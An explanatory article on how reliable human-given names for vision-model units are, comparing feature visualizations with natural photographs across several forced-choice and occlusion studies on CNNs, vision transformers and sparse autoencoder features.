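# How reliable are the names people give to vision-model features from feature visualizations?

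## How a unit in a vision model is pictured and named

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and usually returns a label such as "cougar" or "bullet train". It contains thousands of small components, each of which responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. Since at least 2009, researchers have tried to work out what individual components respond to. They usually gather images that a component responds to strongly, decide what the images share, and write down a word or phrase. The best-known way to get such images is feature visualization, which produces them artificially. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier proposals to use feature visualization for auditing models.

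Suppose an auditor is checking a model that labels animal photographs and finds a component that responds strongly to pictures of cougars behind wire mesh. The auditor names the component "wire fence" and reports that the model relies on fences to recognise cougars. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) shows a similar component in a model trained on ImageNet, a collection with about 1,300 training photographs for each of 1,000 labels. The region where that component responds strongly covers both a cougar and the wires in the same picture. Whether the auditor's report is true depends on what the component computes, where the pictures came from, and how much the auditor means by "wire fence".

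### Units and their activations

Most of the experiments with people used convolutional networks. Such a network slides small filters across the image, layer after layer. Each filter yields a grid of numbers, one per position, and this grid is a channel. To get a single number for the whole image, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, take the average over the grid:

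f(x) = (1 / HW) · Σ a(h, w; x)

Here x is the image, H and W are the height and width of the grid, and a(h, w; x) is the channel's value at row h and column w. The channel is the unit, and f(x) is its activation. Averaging discards position and extent, so a faint fence across the whole frame and a small, sharply focused patch of fence can produce the same f(x).

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the word more widely, for any function that turns an input into one number. This covers single neurons, channels, weighted combinations of neurons, and the features of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active parts. The question of how reliable a unit's name is applies to all of these.

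### Making an image that excites a unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, treated the search for an exciting image as an optimization problem. They held the network's weights fixed and varied the pixels:

x* = argmax f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The constraint fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without it, an optimizer could raise the activation of many units just by scaling the pixels. The procedure, called activation maximization, starts with an image of random pixels. The computer calculates the gradient of f, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise the activation, and takes a small step in the direction of the gradient, x ← x + η∇f(x), where η sets the step size. It then rescales the pixel values to the permitted overall size and repeats the process until the activation hardly rises.

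This climb may not reach the highest peak, because f usually has many. Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random starts per unit, on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts ended at roughly the same pattern, and they concluded that one picture could characterise a unit well. Those networks had three hidden layers, and the finding did not hold for every unit in later, larger networks.

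The plain procedure also fails on larger networks. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that unconstrained optimization on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as Inception V1, produces an image full of fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. They attribute part of the noise to layers that skip or pool positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The remedy is a regularizer, a penalty or restriction that pushes the result towards a more natural image. In the penalty form, the procedure maximizes f(x) − λR(x), where R(x) grows as the image gets less natural and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

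Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sort the regularizers into three families. Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step, which suppresses noise but also real edges. Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The third family uses a learned prior, often a second network that generates realistic images, and searches only among its outputs. This gives the most photographic results, but a viewer cannot be sure which parts came from the unit and which from the generator. The three researchers ran 2,560 steps for each of their own pictures, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5 per cent. People chose those settings because the results looked good, so a feature visualization reflects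 their choices as well as the unit.

### Picking photographs from a dataset

A unit can also be pictured without optimization, by running a collection of photographs through the network, sorting them by f(x) and keeping those at the top, which are called natural exemplars. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) took its exemplars from ImageNet's validation images and found that people who saw them predicted a unit's response better than people who saw synthetic images. Erhan and colleagues had already described the method's drawbacks in 2009. Someone has to decide how many photographs to keep and how to combine them, and it is hard to tell by looking which part of each photograph produced the activation.

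Photographs are varied and can show what activates a unit moderately as well as what activates it most. An optimizer normally produces one extreme example. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit whose single optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they made the optimizer produce several dissimilar images, some had no eyes, so fur texture became the better guess for what the unit detects. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

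Proponents of optimization argue, with good reason, that it can separate features that usually appear together in photographs. Dog eyes nearly always appear in dog faces, so an auditor can't tell from nine photographs of dogs whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. An optimizer that starts from noise need not produce a face if eyes are enough to activate the unit. In three pairs of pictures in *Feature Visualization*, the top photographs suggest baseballs, animal faces and clouds, while the optimized images suggest stripes, snouts and fluffiness. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that everything in the optimized image is there because it raised the activation, which makes the image causal evidence in a way that a photograph is not. They would still use photographs to check how the unit behaves in practice and whether something else activates it too.

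Singla and Feizi applied the same reasoning to their cougar photograph. Their heatmap, an overlay marking where the unit responded most, did not show whether the unit was responding to the animal or the wires. They then used optimization to alter the photograph and increase the unit's activation, a technique they call a feature attack. This made the wires more prominent, so they interpreted the unit as responding to wires.

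Zimmermann and colleagues raise two weaknesses in the argument. Regularizers also shape the picture, so not everything in it comes from the unit. And knowing which image activates a unit most tells us little about how the unit responds to other images, including most photographs. They also point out that the claim can be tested, because people who have learned from a picture what activates a unit should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change its activation.

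### Three claims behind one name

A person who labels a unit "wire fence" may be making any of three claims. The response claim is that images with wire fences excite the unit and other images do not. The cause claim is that the fence itself excites the unit, rather than something that tends to appear with it. The reliance claim is that the model's decision depends on the fence. The auditor needs the reliance claim for the report, but the pictures are mostly evidence about the response claim.

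The response claim requires a name to fit the pictures that activate a unit and to exclude those that don't, but the top images test only the first requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" fits all three pictures that activate the unit, so a person who sees only those will accept it, but it fits the other three equally well. "Dog" excludes the three pictures that don't activate the unit, but it also excludes the cat. Only "pet" meets both requirements. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025) described this kind of matching as still lacking a rigorous theoretical foundation, and derived statistical guarantees for it. The guarantees cover only the response claim, because they concern how well a concept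 and an activation match across images.

A unit's name can fit every image in the dataset and still be wrong. Suppose a unit is named "fence", and every fence in the dataset stands in front of a certain kind of concrete wall that appears in no other photograph. If the unit actually responds to the concrete, it will respond to every picture with a fence and to no others, so no test on the dataset could reveal the mistake. The unit would not respond to a fence in a meadow, where the concrete is missing.

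Testing whether the object named in a unit's label affects its activation requires changing the image. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as a comparison of the unit's activation with the concept present and absent in the same surrounding image. The paper focuses on concepts that lower the activation, which a search for exciting images misses. For concepts that raise it, *LINE* (2026) describes a practical version of the test on photographs of places. An image-editing model removes only the named object, and the unit's activation is compared before and after. The result is only as reliable as the edit. If the editor removes a fence but also smooths the wall behind it, either change could explain a difference in activation.

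Suppose the edit comes out in the auditor's favour, and the activation collapses once the wires are gone. The reliance claim can still fail. If the unit sits in the last layer before the output, the model's score for a class c is a weighted sum over the units of that layer:

s_c(x) = Σ_j w_cj · f_j(x) + b_c

where w_cj is the weight from unit j to class c and b_c is a constant. If the weight from the fence unit to "cougar" is close to zero, the unit can respond to every fence in the dataset without moving the cougar score. The weight may also be large and the label still safe, because the animal's face and coat supply enough evidence without the fence. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) credits causal mediation analysis, a method for tracing effects through intermediate steps, with the general distinction between information that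 is present in a representation and information the model uses. Borowski and colleagues mention a 2018 suggestion by Morcos and others that units with easily understood features matter less to a network. If that holds widely it is bad news for auditors, who can name only the units they understand.

Singla and Feizi's measurements show that a classifier can rely on two features to very different degrees even when people have judged that both merely accompany the object. They added noise to the regions where a feature responded and counted how many of 65 images a standard ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, then got wrong. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, or one image, for a feature of the class "bullet train", and by 46 points, or 30 images, for a feature of "wok". Because noise damages everything in the region, these figures measure dependence on a part of the picture, not specifically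 on the thing someone named. The ResNet-50 was also not the network whose units people had looked at.

*FaCT* (2025) describes a model of the same name that is designed to compute its output through a set of concepts, so a researcher can calculate what each concept contributed instead of guessing. The calculation shows how much the model relies on a concept as the model computes it, but a person still has to find the right word for that concept.

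The auditor's report could therefore be true even if the unit's name were wrong. The report is about the model, and one can test it without the unit by editing fences out of cougar photographs and checking whether the label changes. The unit gives the auditor a reason to test fences rather than any of many other things.

### Shortcuts, core and spurious features

An auditor cares about the fence because it would be a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Work on individual features usually uses the word for the cue behind the rule, which is something that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. For example, green pasture can predict "cow" in training images,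 but a model that relies on it may miss a cow on a beach.

Singla and Feizi classify features as core or spurious. In their study, a core feature is always part of the object's definition, while a spurious feature tends to appear with the object but is not part of it, as fingers do with "band aid". At first they told annotators that a feature is spurious if it could be removed without changing the label. Annotators then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Asking whether the feature is part of the object's definition fixed this problem. Neither definition covers what the model does, so a spurious feature is a shortcut only if the model also relies on it.

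Whether a unit is judged core or spurious also depends on its name. The unit from the opening example counts as core if it is named "cougar" but spurious if it is named "wires".

Some units have no single right name. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is a unit in Inception V1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a quality that cats and cars might share and concluded that there was none. By contrast, a unit that responds to many kinds of ball can still be named with one word. For the class "cougar", a unit that responds to both cats and cars would be core in some photographs and spurious in others. If an auditor's nine exemplars all showed cats, the auditor would not see that the unit also responds to cars.

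A human-annotated shortcut audit is a search for shortcuts in which people look at images of a model's features and judge each one core or spurious. Its steps build on one another, so a wrong turn early on carries through to the verdict:

1. Choose the images that will stand for the unit: synthetic pictures, photographs or a mixture.
2. Find out which part of those images drives the activation, and whether the most exciting images represent the unit's ordinary behaviour.
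3. Collect a name from people and check it against images they have not seen.
4. Judge, for a given class, whether the named thing is core or spurious.
5. Test the result by changing the named thing and measuring what happens to the unit and to the model's label, ideally in a model where someone planted the shortcut and the right answer is known.

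## Choosing which images to show: synthetic pictures or real photographs

An auditor who wants to name a unit must first choose pictures to represent it. Proponents of feature visualization had argued for years that synthetic images isolate what a unit responds to, but nobody had measured how well such images help people understand units in the middle of a network. Borowski and colleagues measured this in 2020, using photographs as the comparison. They asked people to predict which new photographs would activate the unit, rather than to name it.

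### One trial of the prediction task

A participant in the forced-choice prediction task sees, on one side of the screen, nine reference images that excite a unit very strongly. On the other side are nine that push its activation as low as possible. In the middle are two query images, photographs new to the participant. One excites the unit strongly and the other drives its activation very low. The participant picks the one that goes with the strongly exciting references by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence. A frame then marks the right answer, and the next trial shows a different unit. There is no time limit, but the computer records response times. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

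The two conditions differ only in their eighteen reference images, which are either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images. An optimizer made nine of the synthetic images by raising the unit's activation and the other nine by lowering it. The queries are photographs in both conditions. Participants need no knowledge of neural networks, because the experimenters tell them only that a computer program has favourite images and ask which query would also be a favourite.

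Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could because they wanted an upper limit on how much the references can help. They ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs by activation and took the weak query from the bottom 20. Because of a bug, the strong query came from ranks 91 to 110, which was lower than planned but still within the top 0.25%. They also mixed in trials where one query was a copy of a reference, to catch people who had stopped paying attention. Participants in the first experiment missed 2 of 180 such trials.

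### Results on Inception V1

The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels of Inception V1. Participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic references and in 92 per cent with photographs. Without references they were correct close to 50 per cent of the time, so they could not reliably tell the answer from the queries alone. On the trials they got right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and much more often said they were very confident.

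A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, repeated the comparison with the same arrangement of eighteen references. Accuracy was 91 per cent with photographs, almost unchanged from the first experiment, and 72 per cent with synthetic images, down from 82. The channels and most of the other conditions were different, and the experiment was not designed to show which change mattered. It would be unwise to quote 82 per cent as the accuracy of feature visualizations in general.

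The second experiment also varied how many reference images people saw. Participants who saw only one strongly exciting image were right about 65 per cent of the time if it was synthetic and 73 per cent if it was a photograph. Publications often show one optimized image per unit, so their readers have only weak evidence of what the unit does. Participants tended to do better with nine images than with one, and adding weakly exciting images also helped. Both changes raised accuracy more for photographs than for synthetic images, and accuracy was higher with photographs in all four arrangements.

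Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than lay people, but they found no significant difference between the 10 experts and 13 lay participants in their second experiment. Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for experts, but there is no sign that experience with neural networks makes up for an unhelpful image. Auditors can therefore recruit annotators from the general public for this kind of judgement.

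Another worry was that researchers publish only the prettiest visualizations. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were ones that either Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert or the experimenters had picked as easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on the 36 random ones, but the difference was significant only when the analysts pooled the results for synthetic images and photographs. Hand-picking seems to matter a little, but much less than the choice between synthetic images and photographs.

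Some channels differed sharply from the averages. For one channel, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic references, while nine did with photographs. For another, it was the other way round. Ten answers per channel is a small sample, but the differences are large enough to suggest that someone who looks at only one kind of picture will sometimes miss a pattern that the other kind would show clearly. Channels that people found easy tended to show clear object parts or shapes. The hard ones had references that differed a lot from each other, shared something that did not match any ordinary human concept, or depended on a very small detail such as an eye.

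Participants rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained a set of photographs, on a scale from −100 to +100. Their ratings varied widely and averaged near zero. A few described the images as exhausting. The experimenters say they were often surprised when participants got a trial right, and could not see how the participants had done it.

### Nine models and 767 units

Inception V1 dates from 2014, and researchers had tuned the visualization method on it. Larger models trained on more data might have had clearer units, since a bigger network has more room to give each feature its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the same task on nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with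 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of the roughly one million in ImageNet. Two were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across them. One was a robust ResNet-50, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input.

The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had to get through practice trials before judging 40 units each. The researchers kept recruiting until 63 people per model and condition had passed the attention checks, which gave 30 answers for every unit. They collected 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed.

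With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine models. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was by then almost ten years old, though most of the differences between models were not significant. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they concluded that none of the differences they found did.

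The researchers could not compare synthetic images fairly across models using the settings that suited GoogLeNet, so they wrote a search that chose settings for each unit. The search made the nine images as different from one another as possible while requiring each set to excite the unit at least as strongly as the best photographs. They left out the vision transformers because the only published method for them relied on adding large amounts of noise, which amounted to searching at random. Photographs beat synthetic images in all seven remaining models.

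The robust ResNet-50 was the most promising case for synthetic images, because an optimizer should find fewer meaningless patterns that raise a unit's activation in a robust network. With synthetic images, people did predict how its units would respond much better than they did for the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than for every other model except GoogLeNet. But they still did far better on the robust model when they were shown photographs.

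People's confidence also predicted their accuracy better with photographs than with synthetic images. In almost every model, people who saw photographs and said they were very confident were right more often than those who said they were not, but with synthetic images this was true of two models at most. Annotators can therefore use their own doubts as a rough guide to which guesses need checking when they work from photographs, but apparently not when they work from synthetic images.

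The researchers released the answers as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The first version, from July 2023, had more than 120,000 responses, each with the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time. They hoped others would use it to build automatic measures, because asking people about every unit is expensive. They estimated that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and about 25,000 dollars.

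### When the query images are less extreme

The 80 per cent accuracy comes from choosing between photographs at opposite ends of a ranking of more than a million. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment with queries closer to the middle, for ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on the larger dataset. The strong query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version, the 95th in the hard version and the 85th in the very hard version. The weak query also moved towards the middle from the other end, while the references stayed as extreme as before.

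The first step up in difficulty, called "medium", changed the task only slightly. One query image was at the 99th percentile, so it still excited the unit more than about 1,267,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs, and the other still came from near the very bottom. Even so, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and came close to chance with synthetic images. The researchers therefore did not test synthetic images on the harder versions. With photographs, accuracy kept falling as the queries moved further from the extremes.

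The test would be unfair if a unit responded very strongly to a few hundred pictures of one kind and moderately to thousands of another, because references from the first group would not help participants judge queries from the second. The researchers looked for such a split by plotting the activations of 15 random units. Each plot showed a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no second peak among the highest activations, so they argued that moderate and extreme images belong to the same regime.

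This defence has two weaknesses. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models in the harder test. More importantly, a single hump does not show that a unit responds to only one kind of thing. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, and both produce a wide spread of activations, the two spreads can overlap and form a single hump. But even if the objection succeeds, it does not help a person who wants to name the unit, because the top images would then leave out part of what the unit responds to.

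A participant could fail the medium task on the auditor's unit, whose nine top photographs all show wire fences, for either of two reasons. The name "wire fence" might be correct, but a moderate activation might come from a small, sharp piece of mesh in a corner, which is easy to overlook. A person then couldn't use the name to predict much outside the top images. Or the unit might respond at moderate strength to window blinds, tennis rackets and knitted jumpers, in which case the name is wrong for most of the pictures that activate it. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and each may be true of some units.

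Either way, the evidence behind such a name covers only a small part of the unit's behaviour. The auditor could reasonably write that the photographs which excite this unit most show wire fences. Calling the unit a fence detector, or saying that the model "sees a fence" in every photograph where the unit is noticeably active, would be a much bigger claim. There are tens or hundreds of thousands of those photographs, and they are of the kind on which participants did worst. A name that isn't explicitly limited to the most exciting photographs is overconfident in the sense that it covers more than the evidence shows, even if the annotator felt quite unsure when giving it.

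An auditor also can't use the easy test to identify the units whose names will stay reliable on harder tests. Accuracy fell for almost every unit as the task got harder, but the size of the fall was only weakly related to initial accuracy. Some units that nearly everyone predicted correctly from extreme queries became hard to predict at the next level of difficulty. To identify the reliable names, an auditor has to include moderate images in the check.

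### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

One reason to expect photographs to work better as references is that the queries are photographs too. Participants can compare photographic references with the queries directly, but with synthetic references they have to work out what, for example, a swirl of fur-like texture would look like in a real scene.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated this complaint and answered that people want explanations of how a model handles natural images, so a good explanation should help with natural images. They added that if optimized images showed more precisely what a unit is sensitive to, as proponents claim, people should have chosen between the queries more accurately with them than with photographs, but they did not.

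Real photographs are useful for predicting how a unit will respond to other photographs, but less useful for finding what causes the response. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that is sensitive to feathers, whose top photographs would probably show birds. A participant who wrongly concludes that the unit detects birds will still choose the right query image, because the query that strongly activates the unit is likely to show a bird too. Both the example photographs and the queries contain the real cause along with the things that usually appear with it.

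An automated version of the task suggests how far such matching can go. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that only measures how alike two pictures look. It uses DreamSim, a similarity model fitted to human judgements of which images resemble each other. Write E⁺ and E⁻ for the strongly and weakly exciting references, q⁺ and q⁻ for the two queries, and s(q, E) for the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The program's probability of answering correctly is

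p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

The first square bracket measures how much more the strong query resembles the strong references than the weak ones. The second does the same for the weak query. The function σ turns the difference between the two brackets into a number between 0 and 1. The constant α was fitted by the researchers to 5 per cent of the units with human scores. The unit's score is the average of p over about 20 trials.

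Across the units in the response dataset, these scores correlated with the human ones at 0.80. Because the human answers were noisy, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick, in each of two models, the 42 untested units it predicted would be easiest and the 42 it predicted would be hardest. They tested these units on 236 new participants, who found them easy or hard as predicted.

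The program only compares how similar pictures look, so it cannot name what any unit detects. People may well reason about causes, but the program reproduces their results almost as closely as the noise allows. A high score on this task is therefore poor evidence that someone has worked out what a unit responds to.

Synthetic images usually excite a unit about ten times as strongly as the best photographs. To make the comparison more even, Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimizer once it reached the photographs' level, but the resulting images had low contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. A better approach is to change the task so that resemblance between images helps less. Zimmermann and colleagues did this in 2021 by covering different parts of one photograph, and found that synthetic images were useful, but no more so than photographs. These results give an auditor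 no reason to prefer synthetic images on their own, though how much better photographs do depends on the task.

### What a right answer leaves open

Participants can also succeed by identifying what a unit does not respond to. Some participants in the 2020 experiments said that if they could spot the weak query, they knew the other one was right. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weakly exciting references but replaced the strongly exciting ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around 25,000th of 50,000, which show almost nothing about the unit. If the weak references were full of corn, for example, a participant could reject the query with corn in it and choose the other without any idea what the unit detects.

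Performance should have fallen to 50 per cent if the task measured only understanding of the unit. It was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials with 62 participants, and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, over 1,840 trials with 46 participants. The difference between these baselines complicates any ranking of models. ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent in the 2023 results and the transformer scored 80, but the transformer is ahead by about 26 points to 23 when each model is measured from its own baseline. A change of this size would not overturn the finding that scale does not help, but the finer ordering of the nine models deserves little weight.

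The control is less of a problem for the comparison between photographs and synthetic images. When participants in the 2020 experiment saw one strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones, they could not answer by elimination, and photographs still led by about eight points. Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs, so it is unknown how much elimination contributes to the larger gap with eighteen references.

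Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tracked their automated score through the training of a ResNet-50 and found that it was above chance before training began, so a score above chance does not show that a network has learned anything. Units in the untrained network appeared to depend heavily on colour, which is easy to match. The score rose steeply in the first pass through the data, then declined slowly as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that early training produces simple detectors of colours and shapes, and that more complicated features, which are harder to interpret, later replace them.

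Geirhos and colleagues also point to a limit on how far success with some units can be generalized to others. The queries were a curated pair from the two extremes, not random test images, and people did well on them because those units happened to be easy for humans to interpret visually. Their theory implies that for every function a viewer reads correctly from a picture, there is another in the same family that the same viewer would read wrongly.

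A score of 100 per cent on the auditor's unit gives some support to the response claim, at least at the extremes, but none to the cause claim or the reliance claim. The support for the response claim is indirect because participants never have to put the pattern into words. One might think "fence", another "cage" and a third "grey criss-cross lines", and all three would click on the same photograph.

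### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoder features

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, while many current vision systems are transformers. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the automated score to cover a wider range of models, applying it to more than 70 million units in 835 models with photographs as references. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. This is a worse result than the one from 2023, when people's answers showed no such decline with photographs. Much of the difference between models came from a group of units near chance level, which some models have and others largely lack. A model with an average of 0.85 can therefore still have many units that nobody could sensibly name.

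Polysemantic units are an obvious possible cause, and sparse autoencoders are meant to separate their mixed responses into features with one meaning each. But in an exploratory test in the same work, the automated score showed no systematic difference between a layer's original units and the features that two kinds of sparse autoencoder extracted from it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used human ratings. It had 16 students without specialist knowledge look at visualizations of autoencoder features and ordinary neurons and mark whether each was interpretable with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Such ratings record whether a pattern seems to make sense, not whether the person could predict anything from it. These can differ, since the 2020 participants found synthetic images neither intuitive nor unintuitive on average and still chose correctly four times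 out of five.

Colin and colleagues ran the largest test of prediction on such features so far. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the models were trained on labelled ImageNet-style categories. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. To avoid the elimination problem, the researchers replaced the two-way choice with a task in which participants studied a feature and then clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected it to respond. A click scores 50 where the feature responds at its average level and 100 where it responds most strongly.

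The larger of the two label-trained models scored 86, and the foundation models scored between 71 and just under 80. As in 2023, models that were better at visual tasks did not score higher, although with six models only a very strong relationship could have shown up. Scores were higher where a feature's response was more tightly confined to one part of the image. A viewer can point to a small bright patch on a heatmap but has to guess what the regions of a diffuse response have in common.

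This study cannot show whether synthetic images or photographs work better for transformers, because every participant saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together. The synthetic images came from a newer method, which *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) had tested with 191 participants, using a version of the task that covers parts of an image. Direct evidence that photographs work better than synthetic images in the forced-choice task still comes only from the earlier experiments on seven convolutional networks.

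The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the training run. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start, about 84 per cent of the DINOv2 features had a reasonably close match in the new set, but only about half of the CLIP and DINOv3 features did. Leaving out the unmatched features hardly changed the models' scores, so people found the unstable features about as easy to locate as the rest. An auditor could give an unstable feature a good name and then fail to find it again after retraining the autoencoder.

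People's confidence was again a poor guide to their accuracy. In a companion task, participants described features in words and rated how sure they were. They were surest about DINOv2, whose features ranked last both for predictable location and for agreement between different people's descriptions. Participants were overconfident, in the everyday sense of feeling surer than their accuracy warranted, even though they had photographs and heatmaps in front of them.

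Developers of sparse autoencoders for vision seldom run tests of this kind. They more often report how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations, or how few features are active at once. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual measures with a score based on how well a language model guesses a feature's activations from a description. They checked this procedure in a user study. The usual measures correlated neither with that score nor with one another, so good reconstruction can't replace testing what people can predict from the pictures.

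## Finding out which part of an image drives the unit

Suppose all nine of a unit's top photographs show a duck on water. The unit might respond to the duck, to the water, or only to the two together, and nobody can tell which from those pictures. The difference matters to an auditor studying how a model recognises ducks, because the duck is a core feature and the water is a spurious one. Shortcuts are hard to name mainly because most photographs that contain the cue also contain the object.

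### Why more photographs of the same kind don't help

The possible explanations disagree only about pictures in which the duck or the water is missing:

| What excites the unit | Duck on water | Duck on grass | Empty pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duck | high | high | low |
| The water | high | low | high |
| Only both together | high | low | low |
| Either one | high | high | high |

All of the top photographs belong in the first column, where the four explanations make the same prediction, so looking at ninety of them instead of nine doesn't help an auditor tell the explanations apart.

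Ranking photographs by activation can also make two things seem more closely linked than they are in the dataset. Suppose a duck adds 10 to the unit's activation and water adds 1, and half of the duck photographs show ducks on grass. Photographs with both a duck and water will still rank highest, so all nine exemplars may contain water even though it contributes very little. The auditor could discover this by looking for ducks on grass further down the ranking. If the dataset has hardly any, someone has to edit a photograph to test the effects of the duck and the water separately.

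Feature visualization was supposed to avoid this problem, since optimization should produce water around a duck only if the water increases the activation. In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people learn what causes a unit's response by looking at such images.

### Hiding a square in two places

Participants had to predict how covering part of a picture would change a unit's activation. The example in the instructions used a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water, along with synthetic images of bird-like shapes. A square covered the bird in one copy of the photograph and the dog in another. Participants had to choose the copy that would excite the unit more, which was the one with the bird visible.

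In the main trials, a computer chose where to put the squares. It took one of the photographs that excited the unit most, tried the square in every possible position and recorded the activation each time. If x_p is the photograph with the square at position p, the two query images were

x⁺ = the x_p with the highest f(x_p), and x⁻ = the x_p with the lowest f(x_p)

and x⁺ was the right answer. The square's sides were 40 per cent as long as the image's, so it covered 16 per cent of the area. The researchers filled it with the average colour of the pixels underneath. Because both queries came from the same photograph, participants could not succeed just by noticing that one query showed the same kind of scene as the references, as they could in the test with two different photographs.

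The experiment covered 18 units of Inception V1, two from each of nine layers. The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analyzed the results of those who passed all the quality checks, 50 in each of five conditions. Each person saw only one kind of reference image. The two lead researchers also did every trial in every condition to estimate the best that people could do.

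| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Two experts correct | Crowd workers' average time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% | 7.1 s |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% | 6.1 s |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% | 7.8 s |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for one square | 66% | 70% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60% | 62% | 3.9 s |

The margins of error on the crowd workers' scores are three or four percentage points. The paper gives 68 per cent for synthetic images in its abstract and 67 in its results section, a difference too small to matter. Accuracy was significantly lower without references than in the other four conditions, which did not differ significantly from one another. Synthetic images therefore helped people, but no more than photographs did.

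To check whether careless crowd workers were hiding a difference, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of their earlier experiment with whole photographs on the same online marketplace. Photographs did better than synthetic images, as they had in the laboratory, so crowd workers' answers can show a difference between the two kinds of image when the task produces one. The experts' four-point lead with photographs is weak evidence for a difference here, because it comes from two people who had designed the experiment and had seen the same pictures several times.

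To make the task easier, the researchers blurred each reference photograph except for the square that mattered most to the unit, so participants knew where to look. Their accuracy did not improve, which suggests that finding the right place in the references was not the main obstacle. A participant who sees a sharp square containing a duck's breast and some ripples still has to decide whether the feathers or the ripples matter to the unit.

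### Rules that ignore the unit

People who saw no references were still right 60 per cent of the time, so the photographs gave some clues to the answer. The researchers compared this score with simple rules that use no information about the unit. Choosing the image whose square was further from the centre gave the right answer 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Choosing the image in which more of the main object was visible gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time, as did choosing the image whose square covered the plainer part of the picture, such as a patch of sky.

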